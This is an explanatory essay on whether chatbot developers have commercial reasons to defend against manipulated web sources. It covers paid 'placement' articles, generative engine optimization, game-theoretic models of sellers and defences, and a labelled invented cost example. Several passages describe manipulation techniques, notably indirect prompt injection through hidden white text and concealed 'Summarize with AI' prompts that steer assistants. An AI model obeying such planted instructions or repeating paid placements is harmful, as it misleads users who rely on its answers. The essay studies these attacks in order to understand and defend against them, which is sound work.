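# Chatbot developers' incentives to defend against manipulated web sources

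## How chatbots choose web sources and how others influence them

A chatbot is a conversational AI product built on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a vast body of existing text. Many chatbots can also search the web before they answer. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do this, as do the AI answers in Google's and Baidu's search engines. The developer (the company that builds and runs the chatbot) decides how it selects pages, but other people write them. Some of those people are selling something, and agencies now publish articles for a fee in the hope that chatbots will repeat them.

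*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites official figures showing that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI services by mid-2026, and that 76% of them said they used these services to answer questions. If a paid article distorts a chatbot's answer, the user bears most of the harm. The developer could filter such articles out, but it is unclear whether it would gain enough to justify the effort.

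### From a question to an answer

When someone asks a chatbot which brand of liver tablets is best, it may answer from what the model learned in training or search the web. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can start a search without being told to when a question would benefit from current information.

A chatbot that searches the web usually rewrites the question first. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about new cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT sends a short string of keywords to a search partner, reviews the results, and may then send narrower queries to other providers. Google, which calls its version "query fan-out", turns a question about a weedy lawn into simultaneous searches on herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The liver question might become searches for rankings, ingredients and side effects.

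These queries go to an index, a stored catalogue of web pages, which returns a batch of candidates. A ranking program scores the candidates and keeps a few. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this set as drawn from the k pages that score highest for the query. A page just below the cutoff does not reach the model, even if its score is almost the same as that of the page above it, so small changes can swap one source for another. Wen and colleagues reworded 30 questions and compared the websites that seven OpenAI and Gemini models cited. Every rewording changed the sites cited by the Gemini models.

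The chatbot then passes the text of the remaining pages to the language model along with the question. Fetching pages and passing them to the model is called retrieval. The model writes one answer from these pages, and the chatbot displays it with links to some of them. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and advises users to check the sources.

Outsiders normally have no access to the ranking program or the model, but they control the pages and can write them to suit both. Tang and colleagues traced a Chinese network of paid articles and found 448 articles, from 176 accounts, with the same headline pattern, which asked which brand of liver-support tablets is best and safest. The researchers use the term "placement" for such an article, which promotes a paying client, often without saying so. The chatbot citations in the same research included a ranking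 of liver pills. It ended by telling patients to choose a brand with clear clinical data, gave the promoted brand as the example, and told them to keep taking it.

### From search engines to answers

Search engine optimization (SEO) is shaping web content to rank higher in search results. Much of it is harmless or useful, such as making a page easy for a search engine to read, but some of it is meant to trick search engines. *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization*, an April 2024 essay from Schneier on Security, recounts the long history of these tricks and the countermeasures against them. Early search engines matched keywords, so scammers hid extra keywords in their pages. Google then began to judge a page by the number and quality of the sites linking to it, and scammers built farms of sites to supply the links. The essay forecast that companies would soon hire specialists to get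 them into chatbots' answers, just as they hired SEO consultants.

People now influence which web sources chatbots use, mostly under the name generative engine optimization (GEO), which means shaping web content so that chatbots cite or repeat it. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2024 study which found that rewriting a page, for instance by adding citations and statistics, made it considerably more visible in generated answers.

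A search results page offers many links, so a reader who distrusts the first can try the fourth, but a chatbot gives a single answer based on a handful of pages. Li and colleagues argue that whether a page is seen depends largely on whether it is among that handful. For a tablet maker, moving a page from just below the cutoff to just above it may be worth a lot of money, while moving it from fortieth place to thirtieth may be worth nothing.

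A GEO agency's work can also be cheaper than search spam, which, as Tang and colleagues point out, typically requires running or breaking into websites and building links to them. The agency only needs chatbots to retrieve its articles, even if no person reads them, so it can publish on platforms that search engines already trust.

Google's guide for website owners says that many GEO "hacks" are ineffective and that seeking inauthentic mentions across the web is less helpful than it might seem, because Google's AI features depend on the same ranking and spam-blocking systems as ordinary search. But Google has an interest in discouraging such attempts, and its rules suggest that some succeed, since its spam policies now expressly cover attempts to manipulate AI responses. Ticong (2026) reported in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that a BBC investigation had found that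 misleading pages could influence Google's AI Overviews and other chatbots.

### Five kinds of influence

A supplement maker that lists its ingredients clearly, links to real trials and corrects its errors is practising honest optimization. Google similarly recommends accurate, current pages with some original content. A chatbot that uses such a page serves its user better, and its developer has no reason to stop it from doing so.

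Undisclosed paid promotion can also consist entirely of true sentences. For example, a product's maker pays an agency, which publishes a ranking under a name that sounds like a news outlet without disclosing the payment. Tang and colleagues follow the Chinese rule that advertising must be identifiable, so they count an unlabelled article for a client as covert advertising even when it is accurate. They accept that this classification depends on the standard used. Wen and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission also requires clear labels on paid advertisements. A chatbot that draws on an unlabelled article passes the promotion on as if it were neutral evidence.

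False content, such as made-up statistics, fake endorsements and nonexistent products, is easier to condemn. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) describes how one researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones.

Web pages can also contain hidden instructions, which direct the model instead of informing it. In 2023 the computer scientist Mark Riedl added white text on a white background to his website, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Bing's chatbot soon described him as one. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 Microsoft report on commercial versions, in which prompts concealed behind "Summarize with AI" links steered assistants towards recommending particular companies.

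Advertisements sold by the developer do not pass through retrieval. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and had launched them in Britain, Japan, Brazil and other countries by August. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises to label ads, keep them visually separate from the answer and not let them influence it. It adds that ads run on separate systems and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter responses. The test's rules kept ads away from health topics, so a tablet maker could not have bought a labelled spot beside the liver question. An article the maker had paid an agency to publish could still have reached the answer, and OpenAI would have earned nothing from it.

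From here on, source manipulation means publishing or altering web content to change what a chatbot says in ways that mislead its users. This includes false content and hidden instructions when they have that effect, and undisclosed promotion when it misleads people about the product or about who is recommending it. It does not include honest optimization or labelled advertisements.

Optimization and manipulation are easier to define separately than to tell apart with a filter. Li and colleagues adopt the view that they differ in intent, not in mechanism. Manipulators add statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing, which good pages also contain. A page that someone has rewritten so that chatbots will choose it may still be factually faithful to the original, in which case checking its facts would reveal nothing wrong.

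### Retrieval and training data

Developers also train their models on large collections of text, much of it from the web, so a claim repeated often enough in that text may shape what a model writes even when it does not search.

That route is slow because a model's training data stops at some date, and later pages cannot affect what it has learned until the developer trains it further or replaces it. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a collection of the standing instructions for its Claude models, gives examples of these dates. The instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 2026, put the end of its reliable knowledge at the end of January 2026. Those for Claude Sonnet 4.6, dated February 2026, put it at the beginning of August 2025, about six months earlier. For anything more recent, the instructions tell the model to point users to web search.

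Retrieval has no such delay. A new page can influence an answer as soon as the index includes it and the ranking program selects it, which may be the day it is published. Tang and colleagues recount that in March 2026 a Chinese national television programme showed a GEO service taking only days to get major chatbots to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category.

Manipulation through training data is easy to confuse with manipulation through retrieval. The Schneier on Security essay describes Riedl's white text as a manipulation of training data, but a chatbot that searches can pick up such a line when it fetches the page. The difference matters for defence because a developer can drop a bad page from retrieval and the next answer will no longer draw on it, whereas a false claim absorbed in training may last as long as the model does. Retrieval also tends to leave links that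 outsiders can use to study it.

### Where a developer can defend

A source defence is anything a developer does to detect, demote, discount or flag manipulated sources. A developer's first chance to do this is when it chooses a search index. Google uses its own. OpenAI has relied partly on other companies. *Introducing ChatGPT search*, its 2024 launch announcement, mentions third-party search providers and material supplied directly by partners, and its *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Bing as a recipient of queries. A developer that uses another company's index depends on that company's spam filtering and has less control over what the index contains.

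Developers can also defend against manipulation when ranking pages. Li and colleagues trained a program to rank an original page above a version of it rewritten to attract citations. Tang and colleagues recommend that developers treat articles from one coordinated group as a single piece of evidence, merge near-copies, and consider the history of the account that published each article. Either method can produce false positives, which are useful pages that the defence wrongly demotes or removes, such as an honest review of liver tablets full of figures and references.

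Some manipulated pages will get past the ranking, but the developer can still influence how much weight the model gives them. Li and colleagues do this by giving the model, along with the pages, written guidance on signs of manipulation and signs that a page is sound. Outsiders cannot easily tell what guidance commercial chatbots receive. Anthropic publishes Claude's core instructions, but the programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that these omit its guidelines on web search and citation.

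Developers can put a warning in the answer itself. Google says that for questions about health or money, it holds sources to a higher standard and its AI Overviews often tell people to verify the information or seek expert advice. Wen and colleagues propose a more specific warning, shown only when the cited pages have clear commercial signals such as sponsorship tags. They argue that users would learn little from a label on every answer and that it could harm honest publishers. Their warning would miss paid placements that carry no tag.

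Finally, a developer can penalise publishers. Google's policies allow it to rank offending sites lower or omit them from results, sometimes after human review. The policies also cover outside material placed on a site mainly to benefit from the site's good ranking, such as a casino advertisement on a medical site. For users in the European Economic Area, Google may rank the section containing such material separately, but it does not apply the manual penalty it uses elsewhere. Penalties hurt most when publishers depend on the developer for visitors, so the owner of a large search engine has more leverage than a company that runs only a chatbot.

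### Motive, ability and action

Commercial pressure is the gain or loss of users, customers or revenue that depends on how well a developer defends its chatbot against manipulated web sources. The questions are whether this pressure is strong enough to make developers defend against them, and what happens to users and the web if it is not.

A developer's motive to defend against manipulated web sources is separate from its ability to do so and from whether it actually does. It has a commercial motive if it loses business when its chatbot gives bad advice about liver tablets, which is unlikely unless somebody notices that the advice was bad. It has the ability if it can exclude paid rankings without also excluding too many honest reviews. It defends its users if it uses that ability and fewer paid rankings reach the chatbot's answers.

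A chatbot developer's incentive to filter out manipulated web sources, its ability to do so, and its decision to act can each exist without the others. A company might have a good filter but leave it off because no customer would notice the difference. It might badly want a filter but not know how to build one. Or it might act because a regulator told it to. After the March 2026 broadcast, China's internet regulator began a campaign against the misuse of AI and later named malicious GEO as a target. A published spam policy is evidence that a company has decided to act, but finding out how much manipulated material still gets through requires checking the chatbot's answers.

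## The arguments for and against expecting companies to defend

Those who expect developers to deal with manipulated sources argue that people who ask a chatbot about liver tablets, for example, want good advice, so a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to provide it. Sceptics can accept this, but they doubt that users can tell good advice from manipulated advice well enough to reward the company for providing good advice.

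### The usefulness argument

A comment on *are we leaving literature to the psychotic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, briefly makes the optimistic case. The post was about people who had been drawn into delusions by their conversations with chatbots and then flooded the web with machine-written text, often hoping to shape later models. According to the post, AI companies were unlikely to fully filter out such text soon. The commenter was "basically not worried", for reasons that would apply equally to paid rankings.

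Google has kept spam rare enough for search to remain useful, even though spammers and search optimizers spend billions of dollars a year trying to influence its results. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had none of Google's anti-spam expertise, software or data. As far as the commenter could tell, spam still had very little influence on their chatbots' answers.

The commenter also argues that developers will make their models as good as possible at finding the truth, because this makes the models more useful. On this view, such a model will be able to recognise spam by itself within a couple of years at most, even if its developer never gives the problem nearly as much attention as Google has over 25 years. Developers also want answers to be relevant, which excludes more of the junk.

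If this is right, commercial pressure to defend hardly matters. Defences would improve as a by-product of something developers already compete on, even if no user ever noticed a bad ranking of liver tablets.

The weakest part of the argument is the observation that spam has little influence. Users have no way to notice a paid ranking that passes for independent advice, so chatbot answers would look much the same to a casual observer whether manipulation was rare or common. Li and colleagues cite measurements of working systems in which manipulation aimed at the model that writes the answer succeeded where traditional search spam failed.

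Google's long experience did not fully protect its own AI answers either. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a spoof article on a personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating it. Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that search experts said people were fooling AI tools with tricks that no longer worked on search engines.

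The hot-dog article is a hard test in one respect, because the web had little else for a model to check it against. Germain expects chatbots to do well on common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, because so many sources agree on it, and badly on product recommendations and recent news. The usefulness argument is probably also strongest for common knowledge. A model searching for the truth can find it easily when many independent pages report it, but the manufacturer of a little-known supplement may have paid for most of what is written about it.

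Some marketers also expect the problem to pass. Dejan's *ai spam*, a post on an SEO firm's blog, predicts that platforms will "inevitably" deploy filters against companies that publish rankings with themselves at the top. Morabito (2026), in *AI trust and the affiliate problem in generative search*, notes that Google corrected similar search spam in September 2024 and expects the same for AI answers, though "not yet". Morabito also advises legitimate brands to invest in "strategic placements" as well as genuine expertise, which suggests that he or she expects placements to be worth the money before the correction comes.

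### Claims that nobody can plainly disprove

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion replied that the dangerous material is carefully written and half mystical, so nobody can easily disprove it or dismiss it as gibberish. Plain nonsense, which the commenter had in mind, may be easy to filter. The participant argued that the dangerous material is more like religious or political propaganda, which search engines have been far less effective against than spam.

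Many paid rankings contain only true statements and opinions, so fact-checking cannot expose them. A ranking might list a tablet's real ingredients, call it a trusted choice and leave out a better rival.

Wen and colleagues consider a more technical form of this objection, that better retrieval systems will reduce the need for rules. They give two examples. Self-RAG trains a model to retrieve pages only when it needs them and to criticise the evidence before it writes. Oreo reorganises the retrieved passages to remove noise. They reply that such methods mainly target false, low-quality or malicious content, whereas commercial optimization often works through accurate pages that break no platform's rules. Users of a more accurate chatbot would still not know that somebody had paid for the page.

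An optimist could answer that a sufficiently capable model would investigate, for example by looking up who owns the site or searching for the same headline elsewhere. This is possible, and it would supply some of the evidence about accounts and platforms that Tang and colleagues consider necessary against coordinated articles. But the developer would have to pay for extra searches on many questions, including those where nothing is wrong. Morabito, a marketer judging from outside, claims that chatbots already save computing power by recycling the listicles (articles that rank products or firms) that come top in search. Cheaper models would weaken the objection about expense, but a developer would still have to decide that the extra checking is worth the money.

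### Why users may apply little pressure

The opposing argument is that developers will not build defences against manipulated sources without commercial pressure, and that users are badly placed to apply that pressure. Users rarely see the manipulation, cannot trace a bad purchase back to it, and seldom switch to another chatbot.

The search consultant Lily Ray notes in eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* that a single answer does not prompt people to do their own research as a page of links did. Germain adds that people do not click on a chatbot's links the way they once clicked on search results, and that the linked page sometimes does not contain the information. Asking the chatbot to justify its answer helps little because, as Wen and colleagues point out, the justification comes from the same hidden process as the answer, and the user still cannot see which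 pages the chatbot passed over.

A user who buys the liver tablets anyway may take them for a year and never learn whether they did anything. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers find its quality hard to verify. *Contesting fake news* (2025) uses a stricter category, "label credence goods", for products with hidden attributes that buyers do not detect even after consuming them. An office chair recommended by a chatbot does not fit this category, because its owner will know within a week if it is uncomfortable. Even a buyer who discovers that the tablets were useless still has to connect them to the chatbot's answer, and the answer to a paid article, and would more naturally blame the manufacturer.

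*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), a study of how AI companies charge for their services, lists industries that exploited such ignorance despite heavy regulation. Carmakers falsified emissions data, and tobacco companies manipulated scientific studies for decades. The comparison with chatbots is loose, because those companies deceived the public themselves, while a developer that neglects source defence fails to stop someone else's deception. But a developer can neglect it without any wrongdoing, just by having other priorities.

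Even users who find out that a chatbot has relied on a manipulated source may keep using it. Germain observes that most people use these tools as the company intends and do not look for alternatives. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes how trust and adoption reinforce each other, so that an early but mediocre tool can be hard to displace. The paper discusses AI systems that help people work out what is true, a category close to chatbots that search the web. Dissatisfied users also need some reason to think that a rival is better, and the rival may have retrieved the same manipulated article.

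The security expert Bruce Schneier and a data scientist blame corporate priorities in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026). They read Google's history very differently from the LessWrong commenter. In their account, two decades of dominance have left Google with a search engine that serves the company more than its users, with results full of low-quality content and sites that exist only to earn commission on Amazon sales.

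The same essay also contains one of the better commercial arguments for optimism. Unlike free search engines that rely on advertising, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions, and they will need to build trust to keep people and businesses paying. But this encourages them to defend against manipulated sources only to the extent that customers can judge how well they do it. A company might instead earn trust through its privacy rules or its labelling of advertisements, and leave its sources much as they were.

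Germain takes a position between the two. In this view, Google and OpenAI do not want their tools manipulated, "to an extent", because users' bad experiences hurt them. Both companies said they already knew about the problem and were working on it, but Germain found that outsiders had to call them out to get it more attention. A user who never learns of the manipulation does not have the kind of bad experience that hurts the company.

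### Work that industry is already paid to do

Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) offers a way to separate problems that companies will solve anyway from those better suited to outsiders. Finnveden advises people who want AI to improve epistemics, the ways in which people and institutions come to know things, to avoid projects that would soon be pointless. A project can become pointless because greater computing power solves the problem by default, or because industry has huge incentives to solve it and will do so with more resources. Building AI agents that can work on a task for longer is an example of what industry will do anyway. Finnveden would rather see outsiders study which kinds of argument help people reach the truth on questions that are hard to verify, and also favours independent organisations that measure how truthful popular AI systems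 are.

Finnveden's distinction, though drawn in another context, also applies to web spam. Every developer wants a model that can read critically, notice contradictions and follow a citation to its source, because these abilities also help with research and office work. Developers will pay for them whether or not anyone manipulates the web. Knowing that a group of accounts works for one agency has hardly any use in a developer's other products, and the same is true of a policy on how to treat an accurate article that somebody secretly paid for. The usefulness argument is therefore a good reason to expect developers to improve critical reading, but a much weaker reason to expect them to identify such accounts or write such policies.

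A lack of feedback may hold back even a developer that wants to do more. Forethought's article on epistemic tools argues that most such tools can become fairly useful by relying on the sensible judgement of the underlying models. Making them very good requires some way of checking their results. Coding agents improved so much partly because it is easy to check whether a program works. There is no equally easy way to check a ranking of liver tablets. Users' ratings are a poor substitute, since someone who gets confident bad advice may be satisfied with it. So on questions where users cannot tell good answers from bad ones, the developer may lack both the motive and the data to improve.

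Public testing could help with both problems. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) warns that AI companies may have an incentive to maximise engagement with their products instead of building the ones that help people most. It proposes open tests of how unbiased and non-manipulative each model is, with regular published rankings. The tests would inform users, whose choices would then reward better systems. One test would swap the organisation associated with a position in otherwise identical scenarios, to see whether a model favours the company that made it. Testers could check the handling of sources in a similar way, by asking a model the same product question with and without known placements among the retrieved pages. Forethought concedes that most people will never look at such scores, and aims them at journalists and opinion leaders. That may be enough, because a developer could lose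 users over a published failure that those users would not have noticed themselves.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple model shows how large the gap between the developer's interest and the users' interest could be. Every number in it is invented, and none is an estimate for a real company. The developer's yearly gain from a perfect defence is

users × share misled × share who find out and blame the chatbot × share who then leave × yearly margin per user

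| Step | Invented value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 100 million people |
| Misled during the year | 20% | 20 million people |
| Find out and blame the chatbot | 2% | 400,000 people |
| Then leave | 5% | 20,000 people |
| Margin per user | $20 | $400,000 |

The developer would gain $400,000 a year, enough for a very small team. If each misled user loses $5 by buying a worse product, users together lose $100 million, or 250 times as much. More users or a larger share misled would raise both totals in the same proportion, because each misled user loses $5 and costs the developer an average of two cents.

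The developer's gain depends heavily on how many misled users find out. If half do, the gain rises to $10 million, which would more than cover a defence costing $5 million a year. If only 2% do, the gain would be far less than that cost. The defence would save users $100 million in either case. Even if every misled user found out, the developer would gain only $20 million, because 95% of them would stay.

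If there is also a 10% chance each year of a press scandal that drives away 0.5% of all users, the expected annual loss is 50,000 users, worth $1 million. Preventing scandals is then worth more than twice as much to the developer as keeping the users who find out for themselves that they were misled. The developer may still not build a good defence, since the cheapest way to avoid a scandal may be to fix the answers to questions that journalists are likely to try.

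The two gains total $1.4 million, before any costs. False positives and slower answers could annoy users, who may well notice a slow answer more readily than a manipulated one. If the defence drives away just 0.07% of users, or 70,000 people, the whole $1.4 million is lost.

### What the example leaves out

Some of the simplifications make the developer's gain look too small. The model counts one year's margin, but a user who would have stayed for five years is worth $100, which raises the estimate from $400,000 to $2 million. People who find out about the manipulation may also tell their friends. A developer that sells advertising has another motive to defend. Wen and colleagues note that firms can benefit from hiding promotion in apparently neutral content instead of paying for a labelled spot. However, some of the benefit of discouraging spammers goes to rival chatbots that read the same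 web, which weakens the developer's incentive.

Business customers could matter more than any of these. One that brings in a margin of $2 million a year is worth as much as 100,000 of the invented consumers, and it can employ people to test what it buys. When Anthropic launched a version of Claude for education, Ftrain's *The Spiders Versus the Web* expressed the hope that large universities would use their buying power to demand information about the provenance and quality of the material Claude collects from the web. But a company that buys a chatbot mainly to write code may not care about product rankings.

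Legal liability would increase the incentive to defend more directly. Germain points out that Section 230, a US law, generally protects technology companies from responsibility for what their users post, but that a chatbot's answer comes from the company itself, so the company could be held responsible. A personal blog post, That Privacy Guy's *I asked Google's AI who threatens the world*, reports that a Munich court has refused to let Google blame the machine for its AI's answers, partly because research shows that hardly anyone clicks through to the sources. If courts made the developer in the example pay even 2% of its users' $100 million loss, it would owe $2 million, more than it stands to lose from departing users and scandals combined.

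The example also ignores defences that come free with better models. Suppose a new model, built for other reasons, cuts the share of misled users from 20% to 5%. Users' losses fall from $100 million to $25 million, as the LessWrong commenter would expect. But the company's gain from retaining users through any further, dedicated defence also falls, from $400,000 to $100,000, which weakens the case for spending money on the remaining manipulation.

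### Predictions

If developers defend mainly under pressure, their defences are likely to be strongest where failures are public, easy to check or costly to large customers. They would focus on election questions, famous hoaxes and products for companies that audit what they buy. Defences would be weak on obscure commercial questions, such as which little-known supplement or local accountant is best. Fixes made after a scandal would be narrow, removing the embarrassing answer but leaving the same method working for other products. Smaller developers would do less because they have less reputation to lose, a point *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* makes about companies that sell access to language models.

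Manipulators appear to be most active where the argument predicts weak defences. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (roughly, "the contest over information behind one AI recommendation", 2026) reports that many of the GEO trade's keenest customers are small or new brands. Sellers of health products, physiotherapy devices and cosmetics are especially willing to pay, because their margins are high and industry standards are immature. The newspaper also found that the trade survived the television exposé of March 2026, which made it better known. Some agencies now call their work "source management".

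The usefulness argument instead predicts that newer models will resist manipulation better than older ones on every subject, including obscure ones, even before any journalist has complained. Researchers could test this by giving successive models from one developer the same manipulated pages, some containing fabricated claims and others containing only accurate but paid-for praise. If newer models reject the fabrications but still repeat the paid praise, the LessWrong commenter and the participant who replied will both have been partly right.

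## What economic models predict

When a developer gets better at filtering out paid rankings, some publishers may stop paying for them and others may pay for better ones, so the value of a defence depends partly on how publishers respond. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, can account for these responses, and researchers have recently used it to model publishers who compete for a chatbot's recommendation. Earlier, economists studied how good a profit-seeking company will want its search engine's results to be.

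### Two sellers and one chatbot

*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) considers two content providers, such as two makers of liver tablets, that compete for the same customers through a chatbot. In each period, each maker decides whether to manipulate the chatbot's ranking. The market is worth 1 per period and customers do not care whose tablets they buy, so each maker gets half if neither manipulates.

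An attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one maker succeeds, it takes the whole market. If both succeed, they share a market that has shrunk from 1 to β, because the chatbot's answers are worse and users trust them less. The table shows what one maker earns in a period, first in Hu's formulas and then with invented values of c = 0.02, β = 0.2, and p = 0.8 or 0.4.

| What happens | One maker's payoff | p = 0.8 | p = 0.4 |
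|---|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| It manipulates, its rival refrains | (1 + p)/2 − c | 0.880 | 0.680 |
| It refrains, its rival manipulates | (1 − p)/2 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Both manipulate | 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c | 0.224 | 0.416 |

In any single period, a maker earns more by manipulating, whatever its rival does. But both earn less when both manipulate than when both refrain, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

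Because the game repeats, fear of retaliation can hold the makers back. In Hu's main version, each maker can see what the other did, and once either has manipulated, both do so forever. How much this threat matters depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. The makers refrain if

δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

Suppose δ is 0.6. Refraining forever is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.6) = 1.25. With a success rate of 80%, a maker that stops refraining earns 0.88 at once and 0.224 in every later period. The later earnings are worth 0.336 today, which brings the total to 1.216, so the maker does slightly better by refraining.

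Suppose the developer improves its defences and halves the success rate to 40%. A maker that manipulates first earns only 0.68 immediately, but the later payments of 0.416 are together worth 0.624, for a total of 1.304. Both makers now manipulate. The defence reduces the immediate gain from manipulating, but it reduces the later punishment by more, because manipulation by both makers now damages the market much less. With these numbers, manipulation is profitable at any success rate between about 12% and 72%, and most profitable at about 42%.

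### How far to trust the paradox

Better defences can encourage manipulation only if users react strongly to bad answers. With the same cost and discount factor, a lower success rate can have this effect only if the market loses more than a third of its value when both makers succeed. If users rarely notice manipulation, the loss will be smaller, and better defences will always make manipulation less attractive, though perhaps not enough to stop it.

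The result also depends on the rival retaliating forever. Hu examines a milder rule, tit-for-tat, in which the rival retaliates once for each offence. The makers then refrain if δ is at least 1 − 2c/p. Under this rule, lowering an attempt's success rate always helps when the attempt has a fixed cost.

Whether a partial defence helps users depends mainly on whether makers were refraining from manipulation before it was introduced. Suppose the defence cuts the success rate of manipulation from 80% to 40%. If both makers refrain at the higher rate but manipulate at the lower one, the share of answers with at least one successful manipulation rises from zero to 64%. If both were already manipulating, that share falls from 96% to 64%. The Chinese trade in paid rankings described by Tang and colleagues suggests that restraint has already broken down in some markets, where a partial defence would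 still do some good.

Restraint is also fragile when sellers differ. Hu shows that it then depends on the seller most tempted to manipulate, such as the one with the cheapest or most effective methods. Makers of liver tablets cannot really see each other's dealings with agencies, only rankings, citations and visits. Hu accepts that such imperfect signals would make restraint harder to maintain.

### Futile defences

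Hu also considers sellers who can choose how strong an attack to make, up to a maximum success rate set by the developer's defences. In one example, the most profitable attack succeeds 42% of the time, so lowering the maximum from 95% to 50% changes nothing. Hu calls such ranges "futile defense regions". Lowering the maximum to between 12% and 42% would reduce the sellers' gains, but the developer would have to push it below about 12% to stop the attacks.

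If this is right, a small defence budget might provide no deterrence, which would weaken a developer's reason to spend anything. But in the example, a seller oddly chooses an attack that fails more often than it succeeds, even though a stronger one would cost no more. It does so because both sellers have the same success rate in this part of the model, so choosing a weak attack also weakens the rival's retaliation. Hu's formulas for sellers with different success rates imply that each would want the strongest attack available if strength cost nothing extra. Futile regions are more plausible when stronger attacks cost more, which Hu also covers.

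If weak attacks cost almost nothing, they can remain profitable however rarely they succeed. Hu therefore recommends raising the cost of attacks as well as lowering their success rate, for example through rate limits and closer review of repeated suspicious edits. At a success rate of 40%, sellers in the example would again refrain from attacking if the cost of an attempt rose from 0.02 to about 0.042, or from $200 to about $420 in a market worth $10,000 per period. A one-time cost deters sellers less than one they pay for every attempt.

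Hu takes realistic values from earlier experiments. In one set of tests, manipulation through outside web pages succeeded at most about 25% of the time, a rate at which it would be profitable in the example. Another set of attacks cost researchers roughly $15 to $450 to run. That cost could be almost nothing or nearly half as a share of the market, depending on how much money the query is worth, so Hu treats the range only as a guide.

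### Why a developer might stop defending

In Hu's model, the developer makes no decisions. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) models the developer's responses to publishers as a repeated Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other reacts. A publisher sees the chatbot's current defence and rewrites its pages to win more citations. The developer then compares the pages before and after the rewrite, works out what the publisher is doing, and adjusts its defence.

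Each page has a quality q, which is how useful its content is to the user, and a manipulation level m, which is how heavily it uses surface features meant to attract citations. The developer cannot observe q directly, but it chooses a defence strength α. A page's chance of citation rises with β_q × q, where β_q is the weight the chatbot gives to quality, and falls with α × m. The correlation between q and m across pages is ρ. When ρ is high, the most manipulated pages also tend to be the most useful.

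The developer wants to reduce citations of the rewritten pages, but it also counts the cost of false positives. For small penalties, its best defence strength is

α* = max(0, (B − μ β_q ρ σ_q σ_m) / (Q + γ))

B measures how many citations the rewritten pages lose when the developer introduces a slight penalty. The developer puts weight μ on false positives, and σ_q and σ_m measure how much quality and manipulation vary from page to page. The denominator limits how large a penalty the developer chooses. In it, Q reflects how the effect changes as the penalty grows, and γ is the cost of a strong defence.

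Suppose B is 0.3 and both μ β_q σ_q σ_m and Q + γ equal 1. The developer's best penalty strength is then 0.3 − ρ, or zero once ρ reaches 0.3. For example, it is 0.2 when ρ is 0.1.

At that point the developer still dislikes manipulation just as much. But honest reviews share the features it penalises, so the loss of useful evidence from even a slight penalty would now outweigh the benefit. This concern is realistic, as Li and colleagues note that such filters can harm answer quality about as much as the attack itself.

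Publishers can make the problem worse. Xu and colleagues find that a publisher may prefer to rewrite pages that were already good, because those pages start with more citations. Paid promotion inserted into an informative article is harder to penalise than a page of pure advertising.

The formula covers penalties on features of the page. Using evidence from outside the page, such as the account histories that Tang and colleagues recommend checking, could be equivalent to a lower ρ in the model, which would again give the developer a reason to defend against manipulation.

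Even a developer that keeps defending may gain little from it. Xu and colleagues simulated five rounds in which a publisher kept rewriting its pages in response to a chatbot that had been warned about generative engine optimization (GEO). The warnings lost most of their effect after the early rounds. The rewritten pages also got worse and accumulated invented details. For example, a page comparing two video games ended up with a claim of "over 100 unique dinosaurs", which its original version did not support.

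### Rewarding facts that can be checked

Xu and colleagues propose rewarding honest editing as well as penalising manipulation. A language model compares a rewritten page with its earlier version and counts the facts that the rewrite made easier to find, provided the earlier version supports them. A page about earbuds gets credit for making their battery life, sweat resistance and weight more prominent, but not for adding "industry-leading". The developer subtracts the credit, up to a maximum, from the page's suspicion score. The developer does not remove any pages, but places those with lower scores earlier in the material the chatbot reads.

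Xu and colleagues tested the reward scheme on three sets of queries, with five candidate pages per query, using small models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compared it with warning the model, removing suspicious pages, and deleting typical GEO phrases. Their main score adds two percentages: the share of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defence removes, and how far those pages end up above or below their visibility before the rewriting. The reward scheme beat the strongest alternative on this score by an average of 12.1 percentage points, with leads from 2.2 to 24.1 points across the nine combinations of query set and model.

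On shopping queries with Google's model, a developer that only wanted to suppress manipulation would do better to remove suspicious pages than to use the scheme. Removal reduced the rewritten pages' visibility by 50.2%, compared with 14.4% for the scheme. But removal also cut the publishers' visibility by about half, so its overall score was close to zero. Removal scores higher than the scheme on these queries if the developer gives suppression more than about 60% of the weight.

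The answers differed little in quality. A language model graded them on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.520 with the reward scheme, 0.515 with removal and 0.506 with warnings. Most of the 12.1 points therefore reflects fairer treatment of publishers, which a developer might value if it needs them to keep writing.

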